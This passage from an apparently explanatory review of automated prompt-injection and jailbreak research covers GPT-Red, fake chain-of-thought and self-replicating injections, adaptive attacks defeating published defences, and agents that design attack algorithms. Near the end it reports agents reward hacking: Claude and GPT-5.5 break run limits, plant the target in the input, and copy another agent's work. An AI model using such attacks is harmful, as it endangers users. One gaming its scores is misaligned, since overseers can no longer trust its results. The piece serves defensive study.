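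The effect of the training was clearest on hard scenarios. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to make a programming agent leak data in ten new scenarios. They progressed at a similar rate on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The evidence is limited because the target was a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and there were only ten scenarios, though the team ran each attacker three times.

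GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false information to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red had a description of the system and had first practised on a close simulation of it, advantages that most outside attackers would lack.

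### What new attacks did the training find?

Early in training, attackers in OpenAI's experiments mostly told the target to ignore its instructions. Later they found more elaborate methods, the best known of which is the fake chain of thought. The attacker imitates the target's private reasoning in text the target will read, and the target treats the planted conclusion as one it has already reached. An early version of GPT-Red found this attack, which succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. A separate team discovered it at about the same time, so the training found a real weakness that people could also find.

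Some of the discovered attacks counted as successes in training, but a defender gains little from learning to resist them. Some exploited loose wording in the rules the target had to follow, so an automatic checker recorded a violation even though the target had done nothing its developer would mind. Others asked for output so deeply nested that the target was likely to make a formatting mistake.

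In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a type of prompt injection that copies itself. An agent reads the hidden instructions, carries out the attacker's task and then repeats the instructions in an email or file that another agent might read. The company compared this to a computer worm. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw it only in simulations, and that the company's published examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents passing it on.

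The attacker pursued replication because OpenAI had made it a goal, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report that quotes the company's post. A model trained in the style of GPT-Red then found ways to achieve it through email and files, and an ordinary GPT-5.5 found another version that worked through a series of Slack messages. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) had already demonstrated prompts that made AI systems copy them, although OpenAI described the attack type as new. OpenAI's work shows that recent models with access to many tools can still be vulnerable, and that an automated attacker can find the weakness once people tell it what to look for. The company has since made self-replication one of the goals in GPT-Red's training.

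### What happened to the defender

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use and trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks. To test the result, the team ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out some entire sets of tasks and all of agentic programming.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded |
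| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% succeeded, compared with 94.8% against GPT-5.1 |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | None succeeded |
| Strongest attacks and task types left out of training | The model resisted between 50% and 89% |

OpenAI also reports "6x fewer failures" than its best model of four months earlier, but only on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. The ratio doesn't show how many failures remain, since a fall from 60% to 10% and a fall from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold. The older model had probably benefited from similar training, because OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the post.

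The result under 4% isn't directly comparable to GPT-Red's 84% on GPT-5.1, because the first is an average over attempts and the second is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack. The last row of the table is the best guide to unfamiliar attacks, and it is much less reassuring than the first. Some of the failures in that row may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score. The tests also left out the extra safeguards around OpenAI's products, so an attacker would probably do worse against the products.

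OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's normal abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. In an earlier controlled experiment, defenders trained by self-play became more robust than defenders trained against an attacker with fixed weights, even when that attacker could practise on them.

GPT-Red finished training before it attacked GPT-5.6. It could revise its drafts after each failure, but its weights reflected what had worked on earlier models. A harder test would be to train it further against GPT-5.6 and see how much its success rate recovers.

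Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to provide a better learning signal for the next attacker. The math suggests that this holds only up to a point. With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of 0.05%, only about 0.4% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. An attacker trained only on direct prompt injections against GPT-5.6 would therefore learn very little, so OpenAI would need to keep training it against older models too, grade the failed attempts or give it much more practice before each attempt. The attacker could learn more from indirect injections, because the strongest of them still succeed fairly often.

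## What happens when an attack is fitted to one particular defence?

GPT-Red and the other attackers described so far mostly faced a model on its own. Many developers add a further defence, such as a filter or a special prompt, and usually test it against a fixed list of known attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations adapted attacks to each of 12 well-known defences. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

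### One loop, four attackers

Every attack in the study repeats four steps:

1. Propose new candidate attacks.
2. Score them by trying them on the defended model and measuring how close each came to the goal.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the method of writing candidates in light of the results.

PAIR, TAP and GPT-Red all fit this description. Nasr and colleagues argue that familiar attacks are enough if the attacker adapts them and keeps trying, and they don't claim to have invented a new kind. In their view, a defence that fails against any version of the loop isn't robust.

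The first of their four versions uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The team tried it on only one defence and considers such attacks unreliable for text. Later evidence supports this view. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) replaced the gradient with random choices in an attack on a small model. The random version did at least as well, succeeding about 33% of the time compared with 25% for the gradient version.

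The second version uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that has no safety training. This model receives the part of the defence's paper that explains the method. It then makes five attempts and gets the target's reply and a score after each one.

The search version doesn't change the attacking model's weights. One language model rewrites earlier attempts and another scores the results from 1 to 10. The program groups candidates by length and how unusual they are, then keeps the best in each group so that one successful style doesn't crowd out the others. It can query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

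The last version is the human competition mentioned earlier, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed an attack into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again.

The team tested four of the defences against the trained attacker. It tested the other eight against both the search and the human competitors in AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent does office tasks while hidden text is meant to make it do something else, such as send an email. A program checks whether the agent took that action, so these results depend much less on a judge model. The team also checked the successful attacks by hand.

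### The assumption behind each defence

Two of the defences rely on prompts to keep the agent on its task. Spotlighting marks untrusted material so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after that material. Such reminders should help if an injection works by distracting the model, but they do little to discredit an injection that presents its own goal as a step in the user's task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models tested. A third prompting defence, RPO, adds a prompt that its designers tuned against known jailbreaks. The trained attacker succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

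Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist unfamiliar ones. As with image classifiers, the resistance did not extend far beyond the attacks used in training. The trained attacker always succeeded against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Meta SecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate, which the search raised to 96%.

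Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that block text that looks like an attack. They rely on attacks looking different from ordinary text. But a note about a company procedure may be harmless in one setting and an attack in another, and a filter that blocked every such note would block a lot of legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The search was given each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, an advantage that outsiders usually lack.

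The last two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the defence treats this as a sign that the text has taken control. This assumes that any successful injection will also make the model fail this test. The trained attacker found text that passed the test and still switched the model to a different task. The model then did that task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. MELON is discussed in more detail below.

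He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that all four classes of defence against prompt injection make the same mistake. They check whether the incoming text looks or behaves like a known injection, though the attacker controls that text. The researchers propose checking whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, because the attacker can't change it.

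### How much protection was left?

The table shows the AgentDojo results for two of the four models. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finished with the defence in place.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
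| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

The search's success rate is far higher than the fixed attack's, but the two rates are counted differently. The fixed attack is a single template, while the search could try hundreds of attacks in each scenario and needed only one to succeed. Running the same search with and without a defence shows more clearly how much the defence helps. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate by one percentage point and PIGuard lowered it by 29, but PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

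Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results but not those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the search's results vary a lot from run to run. Its success rate against GPT-5 Mini was slightly higher with the Protect AI filter than without it, although the team left some scenarios out of that figure.

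### What is it worth to know how a defence works?

MELON runs the agent twice. The first run is normal, and MELON records every action the agent takes through its tools. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes one of the same actions again, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON treats the tool output as containing an injection.

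MELON therefore assumes that an injection will have the same effect in both runs. Nasr and colleagues first attacked it on Llama 3.3 70B using a search that had no information about how the defence worked. The search succeeded 76% of the time because it happened to find injections that took effect only in the first run. When the team added full details of MELON's method and code, the search soon found a way to write injections that behave differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

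Without any defence, the search succeeded in every scenario on this model, so MELON protected 24% of scenarios from an attacker who didn't know its method and 5% from an attacker who did. Each figure probably comes from a single run, so the gap is approximate.

*Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes a similar test in which AI coding assistants read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence, DRIFT. The assistants designed attacks using hidden prompts and assumptions they found in the code, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%. A company could keep its code private, but published defences are already public, and cryptographers have assumed since the 19th century that an attacker will learn how a system works. Secrecy wouldn't have been enough here anyway, because the participants in the competition weren't told which defences they faced, if any, and still produced 69 successful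 injections against MELON.

### How far can a program get by learning from failures?

In the attack on Data Sentinel, the loop made good use of a failure pattern. The trained attacker began with simple prompts, which all failed with similar low scores. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of the defence. Its scores rose more gradually against other defences.

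This only works if the score contains enough information. Nasr and colleagues say that a pass or fail score would make their search little more than random guessing, so they gave it the target's replies as well as a score from 1 to 10. But a richer score also gives the attacker more to exploit. During the attack on StruQ, where the goal was to make the model output a fixed phrase, the attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing much about the defence. Hofer and colleagues found a related problem when they used TAP for prompt injection. Only 29.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 that their judge marked as successful had worked, so the program often pursued attacks that had failed.

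The search also usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and the team noticed no completely new strategy. A record of failures helps a program improve the approaches it has tried, but it contains no information about others.

The human participants together succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search faced, while the search succeeded in 69%. In the other nine, the search's record contained only failures even though a working attack existed.

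The search does better when compared with individual people. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search outperformed the other two. The search also ran only once in each scenario, and restarting an automated attack can help a great deal. In the experiments by Hofer and colleagues, injections that TAP generated to work across many tasks succeeded only 4.7% of the time against GPT-5, but over four separate runs they succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs of user task and attacker goal.

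(The competition's own tables complicate the claim of complete success. They list a success rate of 0.0% per submission for some pairings, including GPT-5 with the Protect AI filter. Either successes were too rare to show after rounding, or those pairings were not among the 29.)

Programs have improved since then. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran 16 AI agents at once in each scenario. The agents worked in teams, posted notes for each other and could look up the best attempts so far. This gave the search several independent starting points, unlike the single search of 2025.

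Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether success in one scenario helped in later ones. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, the swarm broke 65% of scenarios within 150 queries without a library of strategies. It broke 95% when it added a strategy to a library after each new kind of success. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, a weaker attacker, using the library raised the rate from 9% to 39%. The library stores successes, as does the most valuable of ASTRA's three stores.

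More detailed information about failed attacks also helped. When the weaker attacker could read the target's private reasoning, its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 27% to 39%. The human competitors of 2025 could also see the agent's reasoning, which may have contributed to their success.

It's no longer clear that people have the advantage. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But these are old attacks reused on new models, and people who could adapt to the new models might do better.

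### Is an attacker with unlimited resources a fair test?

Nasr and colleagues set no realistic limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a defence can rely solely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is beyond current technology. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

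Most of these defences would probably also have failed against an attacker with modest resources, since the median successful search against Gemini 2.5 Pro took between 14 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search failed, so they understate how many queries it takes to break the defences, PIGuard in particular.

A real attacker may worry less about money than about being noticed. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives attacks of the same type the same limited number of queries, partly because repeated suspicious queries can expose the attacker. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, point out that the search by Nasr and colleagues assumes the attacker sees the target's full output. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page usually can't see how a stranger's agent responds to it. But an attacker can often practise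 on their own account with the same product, where they can see every reply.

A defence that only increases the number of attempts an attacker needs can still be useful in these conditions. In the competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, and 0.4% succeeded once MELON was added. That is about one success per nine submissions without MELON and one per 250 with it. A service that blocked users after a few dozen suspicious attempts would stop many attackers if it used MELON, but few if it didn't. The figures are rough because the competition rewarded short attacks, which encouraged people to keep submitting variants of attacks that already worked. On GPT-5, MELON's effect was small and inconsistent.

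Repeated attempts can still defeat a defence of this kind. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 under an adaptive attack on programming agents. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so the model resisted repeated attempts better than its single-attempt rate would suggest. Even so, the attack would usually succeed against a defender who can't limit the number of attempts.

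Making attacks harder to find also helps less if the attacker can reuse them. An attack that takes a week to find requires little effort per victim if it then works on thousands of people. Hofer and colleagues tested reuse with the injections they had designed for many tasks. On GPT-5, these worked on new combinations of tasks in familiar areas such as banking and email, but never on travel bookings, which the team had left out when designing them. An attacker may therefore have to repeat the work for each new area.

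Nasr and colleagues also mostly tested each defence alone, whereas a careful developer would combine several. They report that their attacks still got through combinations of filters. Adding a filter to Meta SecAlign, a trained model, lowered the search's success rate from 96% to 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard. The combination with PIGuard stopped about a third of the attacks, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73% to 38%.

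The team chose the attack it thought most likely to work on each defence. This is reasonable when the aim is to show that a defence can fail, since a real attacker would do the same. But the percentages come from different attacks on different tests, so, as the team acknowledges, they can't be used to rank the defences.

### Did other teams find the same collapse?

Later studies confirmed that adaptive attacks do better than fixed ones, but most found a smaller difference. In one, He and colleagues retested seven defences on a small model, Qwen3 4B. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. This difference may be overstated, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had picked for being vulnerable.

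Chen and colleagues attacked Meta SecAlign with a small model trained by reinforcement learning. On some of AgentDojo's hardest tasks, their attacker succeeded 21.88% of the time, while no fixed template exceeded 3.12%. The attacker's rate is far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reported, but the tasks were harder and it had at most 260 queries per task.

Nasr and colleagues have not released the code for their search, so other teams have to rebuild it from the description. Chen and colleagues' version succeeded 13.9% of the time on banking tasks against GPT-5 Nano, while their own trained attacker reached 36.57% with the same number of queries. The rebuilt search may be weaker than the original. If it is faithful, the comparison again shows that a defence can resist one good adaptive attack but fail much more often against another.

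### Which defences have held up since?

He and colleagues built a defence called RETA on their idea of checking each action against the user's request. They trained a model to explain why each action follows from the request before taking it. They then attacked the defence in six adaptive ways, including a search modelled on the one by Nasr and colleagues. No attack reached a 10% success rate, and the average rates on two small models were 2.92% and 3.75%.

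This is the closest any of these defences has come to passing a comparable test. But each adaptive attack covered only 40 cases, so a rate below 10% means at most three successes, which is compatible with a true rate of about 20%. RETA's designers also ran the attacks themselves, and another team might try harder to break it or give the attacker a stronger model.

An attack that never succeeds can also make a defence look more robust than it is. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to break another trained defence with an automated attacker. For most combinations of model and defence, every attempt earned a reward of zero, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly doesn't count this as evidence of robustness, because a better attacker, or one rewarded for near misses, might have succeeded.

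The more promising defences limit what an agent can do, even when an attack manipulates its model. CaMeL makes the agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted material, so an injection can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues excluded such defences because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen, so their study is not evidence against this approach. They warn that it suits only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

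*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly generated injections, which succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 17.5% without a defence. With CaMeL, the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With a filter called PromptArmor, 7.5% of the attacks got through and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. The injections were not fitted to either defence, so this test was easier than the one the 12 earlier defences failed.

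Narisetty and colleagues fitted an attack to Progent, a defence of this kind that checks each of an agent's actions against rules before allowing it. A language model writes the rules and can relax them during a task, so the attack tried to persuade that model to permit a harmful action. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the fitted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. The team suspects its attack was weak because wording mild enough to reassure the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. The agent was a small model, and its task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent. The team's company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle.

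*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This success may not carry over to jailbreaks, because a program can search an answer for a known secret much more easily than it can decide whether advice is dangerous.

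Some newer models resist far more attacks even without an added defence. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Gemini's external safeguards and told their swarm to make the agent take an action unrelated to the user's request. Most of these actions were harmless, so the test measured whether the model would ignore a stranger's instruction, not whether it could recognise harm. Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood the strongest attacker in 1% of scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon withstood it through the first 150 queries in 87% of scenarios, and through all 320 in 66%.

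The 2026 survey *EvalSafetyGap* calls robustness of this kind "bounded rather than absolute", because it depends on the attacker's strength and the attack's duration. The strongest attacker in the swarm experiments was Gemini 4 Argon itself. Three weaker Gemini models almost never broke Argon within 150 queries, so a tester with only those models would have recorded it as nearly unbreakable.

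## Can AI agents design new attack algorithms?

The attackers described so far write attack texts meant to work on a particular model in a particular situation. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red to do this, but people designed the search and training methods around it. An agent can also write the algorithm that searches for attacks. This may be more useful to a red team, which could run the same algorithm on each new model to get new attacks. Writing the algorithm is also closer to the work of the researchers who broke the image defences, since they had to find out why an attack had failed and build a better one.

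### Exercises and real defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break defences for image classifiers. An agent received a defence's code and had to write a program that produced adversarial examples within the usual limit on pixel changes. The test had 51 implementations of published defences and 24 exercises from an online course, which were shorter, clearer rewrites of published defences. A defence counted as broken if the attack cut its accuracy to less than half of what it was on ordinary images.

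Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences (17% by another count in the same paper). The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer exercises (54%) and more real defences (21%), but it too did far worse on real code.

Carlini and colleagues had the agent work in four steps, which shows where it got stuck. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 51 real defences:

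| Step | Defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image in a standard form | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
| Make a one-step gradient attack work | 13 |
| Make an attack with many steps work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before the agent had attacked anything. Research code is often messy, and some of it is old. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The agents mostly didn't face such problems in the exercises, which probably explains much of the gap.

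The later failures are more relevant to attack design. Some defences contained a step with no usable gradient, and the agent couldn't find a substitute for it. Others had a gradient that didn't lead to a successful attack, and the agent never found the right fix. Both are kinds of hidden gradient, which Athalye and colleagues showed how to get around in 2018. Giving the agent the published attack on a defence made no significant difference, so it evidently had trouble applying the idea.

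These models were from early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. The test is still useful for separating two skills: understanding a particular defence, and strengthening an attack that already basically works. The best-known later study mainly tested the second skill.

### A number for the agent to lower

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, published in March and updated in November, asked agents to improve white-box attacks on language models. These attacks search for a string of tokens that makes the model produce a chosen text, called the target. The search needs a number that shows how close a candidate string has come, and the study used the token-forcing loss:

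L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the input, including the attacker's string, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the target. For each target token, p is the probability that the model would produce it next, given the input and the target tokens before it. The formula takes the logarithm of each probability, adds them up and reverses the sign. The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the target, and rises as the target becomes less likely.

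Suppose a target has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The loss is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. If a change to the attacker's string raises the second probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. The model still wouldn't reliably produce the target, but the lower loss shows that the change helped.

In the main experiment, the targets were random tokens. Persuasive wording can't make a model output them, so the loss measures only how well the algorithm searches. Panfilov and colleagues also removed the jailbreak-specific parts of earlier methods, such as penalties for refusals. A method that ranks low here may therefore still be a good jailbreak.

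### The loop

The agents worked in a loop called autoresearch, after a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Each round went like this:

1. The agent reads a library of 33 earlier attack methods, their results and its own log.
2. It proposes a variant and writes it as a program.
3. The program runs with a fixed budget of computation, so a variant can't win just by running longer.
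4. The agent inspects the loss, records what it tried and what to try next, and starts again.

The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, working through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. For comparison, the team used Optuna, an ordinary program that searches for good settings, to tune 25 of the earlier methods with 100 trials each. The tuned methods are a fairer baseline than the same methods with default settings, since tuning alone cut one method's loss on new targets from 4.04 to 2.24.

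Claude's sixth variant already beat the best result from Optuna's 2,500 trials. Optuna also overfitted. Its loss kept falling on the targets used for tuning but not on new ones. Claude's gains mostly carried over to new targets.

### What the new algorithms achieved

The team then tried the agents' algorithms on Meta SecAlign, one of the trained defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. The attack had to make the model print a fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best algorithms from Claude and from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, succeeded in all 50 cases. The best of the tuned earlier methods succeeded in 82%. The agents had developed their algorithms on random targets, using small models from the Qwen, Llama 2 and Gemma families, and had never worked on prompt injection or Meta SecAlign. Their algorithms also beat existing methods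 by a wide margin on a safeguard model, which screens requests for other systems.

A perfect score on 50 cases means the true rate is probably above about 94%, so the lead over 82% is unlikely to be due to chance. The team included one of Claude's algorithms in its comparisons partly because it did very well on Meta SecAlign, and choosing an algorithm after seeing its results biases its score upward. But an algorithm from a different agent also reached 100%.

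The result is less alarming than it sounds. Printing a word is a simple goal that older attacks already achieved in most cases. The new attacks also need the model's weights and work on tokens directly. Some of the strings would split into different tokens if someone typed them as text, and might then fail.

The gains were also uneven. The table compares the loss on new random targets for Claude's best algorithm and for the tuned earlier method with the lowest average loss. Panfilov and colleagues report these losses as averages per token.

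| Model | Tuned earlier method | Claude's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.16 | 4.49 |

On Llama 2, Claude's algorithm did worse than several earlier methods with their default settings. On Gemma 2, an untuned earlier method reached 0.27 and beat both. Meta SecAlign is built on Llama 3, where Claude's algorithm has one of its two large leads. (Whether an algorithm developed on one model should be expected to work on others is a question for the study of transfer.)

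### Did the agents learn from methods that failed?

To find out how much the agents relied on earlier work, the team repeated the experiment with only GCG in the library. GCG is a standard attack from 2023 that uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, tries them and keeps the best.

| Agent | Best loss with the full library | Best loss with GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
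| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

A loss of 0.12 per token means that the model gives a typical target token a probability of about 89%, compared with 12% at a loss of 2.12. Even the 2.12 result wasn't all Claude's own work, because the agents had internet access and Claude found another published method online. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the settings of GCG.

The library therefore matters a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show which part of it helps. The full version contained both the methods and their results, including the poor ones. An agent may benefit from knowing what failed, or it may just need good components to build with. Giving it the 33 methods without their scores would distinguish between these explanations.

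Of the 124 versions in Claude's main run, at least 87 changed only the settings of an earlier version, and most of the others combined published ideas. The first version mixed several methods and did poorly, with a loss of 5.24, so Claude dropped it. The sixth combined two published techniques that became the basis of nearly everything that worked. One lets each position in the string hold a blend of tokens and gradually narrows the blend to a single token, and the other adjusts how gradients flow back through the model.

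One failed design turned out to be useful. Version 19 changed how the program adds up the losses of several searches running side by side. Neither it nor its variants got below 9.11, but Claude later merged the change with the sixth version, and 46 rounds of tuning brought the result down to 0.12, the best of the run. Panfilov and colleagues point out that the change is equivalent to rescaling the search's step size, so the winning algorithm was in effect two published techniques with better settings. Kimi K2.6, working separately, arrived at the same two techniques.

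The few new ideas came when tuning stopped helping. A search can get stuck on a string that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Claude added a counter that detected when a search had stalled and triggered the random replacement of some tokens. A later version first returned to the best point found so far. The team calls such methods the main source of new ideas, but in this run they reached only 0.37 and 0.90, well short of the record. In the runs against the safeguard model, however, the best algorithms did include new modifications.

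Experience can also mislead an agent. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven models 36 long engineering tasks and tested how access to notes from other tasks affected their scores. With those notes, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average score rose by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017. Notes made within a single task usually helped, but they sometimes passed on a wrong conclusion or kept the agent working on a poor solution. The same risk applies to ASTRA's notes on which strategies to avoid.

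### Gaming the score

An agent that has run out of ideas for improving an algorithm can still lower the loss by exploiting the test. Claude began to do this late in one of the safeguard runs, from about version 95. It made the attack string longer than the rules allowed, looked for lucky random starting points, and started each search from the previous best result, which got around the limit on computation. The loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but the gain did not carry over to new targets.

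GPT-5.5 found a subtler shortcut within eight attempts. The input had room for the whole target, so GPT-5.5's program put the target in the starting string, which makes a model more likely to repeat it. This trick works on any target, so testing on new targets didn't expose it. GPT-5.5's loss on them was 0.04, the lowest of any agent. The weakness appeared only on Meta SecAlign, where the trick did worse than the tuned earlier methods. The team told GPT-5.5 to stop using the trick and left it out of the main comparison. In another run, GPT-5.5 found that a Claude agent was using the same machines, looked up Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The team stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point.

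Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, and it also occurs outside attack research. *BAITBENCH* (2026) attributes it to the wide choice of actions, vague goals and broad permissions that research agents usually have. Its tasks contain a planted shortcut that raises the public score but ruins the result on hidden data. GPT-5.5's trick would have passed a check on hidden data, so attack researchers also need to test an algorithm on a different task.

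Having another model read the agent's work is not enough either. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested language models as monitors of complete research records, and all of them missed many cases. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports an encouraging result. It followed a line of agents that rewrote their own software and were selected by score. On programming tasks outside the selection test, the rate of gaming fell from 55% to 32% along the line, even though selection by score might be expected to encourage gaming. A rate of 32% is still high, and nobody has identified which rewrites lowered it.

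### Agents that rewrite the attack program

An agent can redesign an attack without access to the target model's weights. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 edited a program that generates jailbreaks for models it can only query. After each edit, the program ran for five minutes, and the agent received a score and details of which attempts had failed on which model. The agent kept the edit only if the score rose.

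They ran the agent against GPT-4.1 with three levels of freedom, for 30 rounds each:

| What the agent could change | Highest ASR in any round | Average ASR in the late rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 55% | 46% |
| Settings and new prompt templates | 83% | 64% |
| The whole program | 85% | 79% |

Tuning stopped helping early here, whereas in Claudini it produced much of the improvement. Letting the agent rewrite the whole program hardly raised peak success, but it kept success high. The score also rewarded variety, and each new template soon stopped counting as new. Each level had only one run against one model, so the differences between levels are approximate.

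The agent's behaviour depended on how robust the targets were. Against four moderately protected models, 90% of its successes came from techniques it had at the start. Those techniques worked only 1% to 2% of the time against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, and the agent turned to two others, one based on a cipher and one on long runs of harmless examples. These two produced 97% of its successes there. Gautam and colleagues call them inventions, which overstates their novelty, because researchers had published both ideas in 2024 and the agent's instructions included a list of techniques and hints for attacking frontier models. Still, the agent changed its approach in response to repeated failure, which programs with a fixed method can't do.

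The resulting attacks had an average success rate of 12.2% on GPT-5.4, compared with at most 1.4% for eight existing collections of jailbreaks. That comparison favours AutoRISE, because the agent had practised on GPT-5.4 and the existing jailbreaks were static. When the team resent the same prompts, only about 29% of those that had worked on GPT-5.4 worked again.

### Committing to an explanation before the attack

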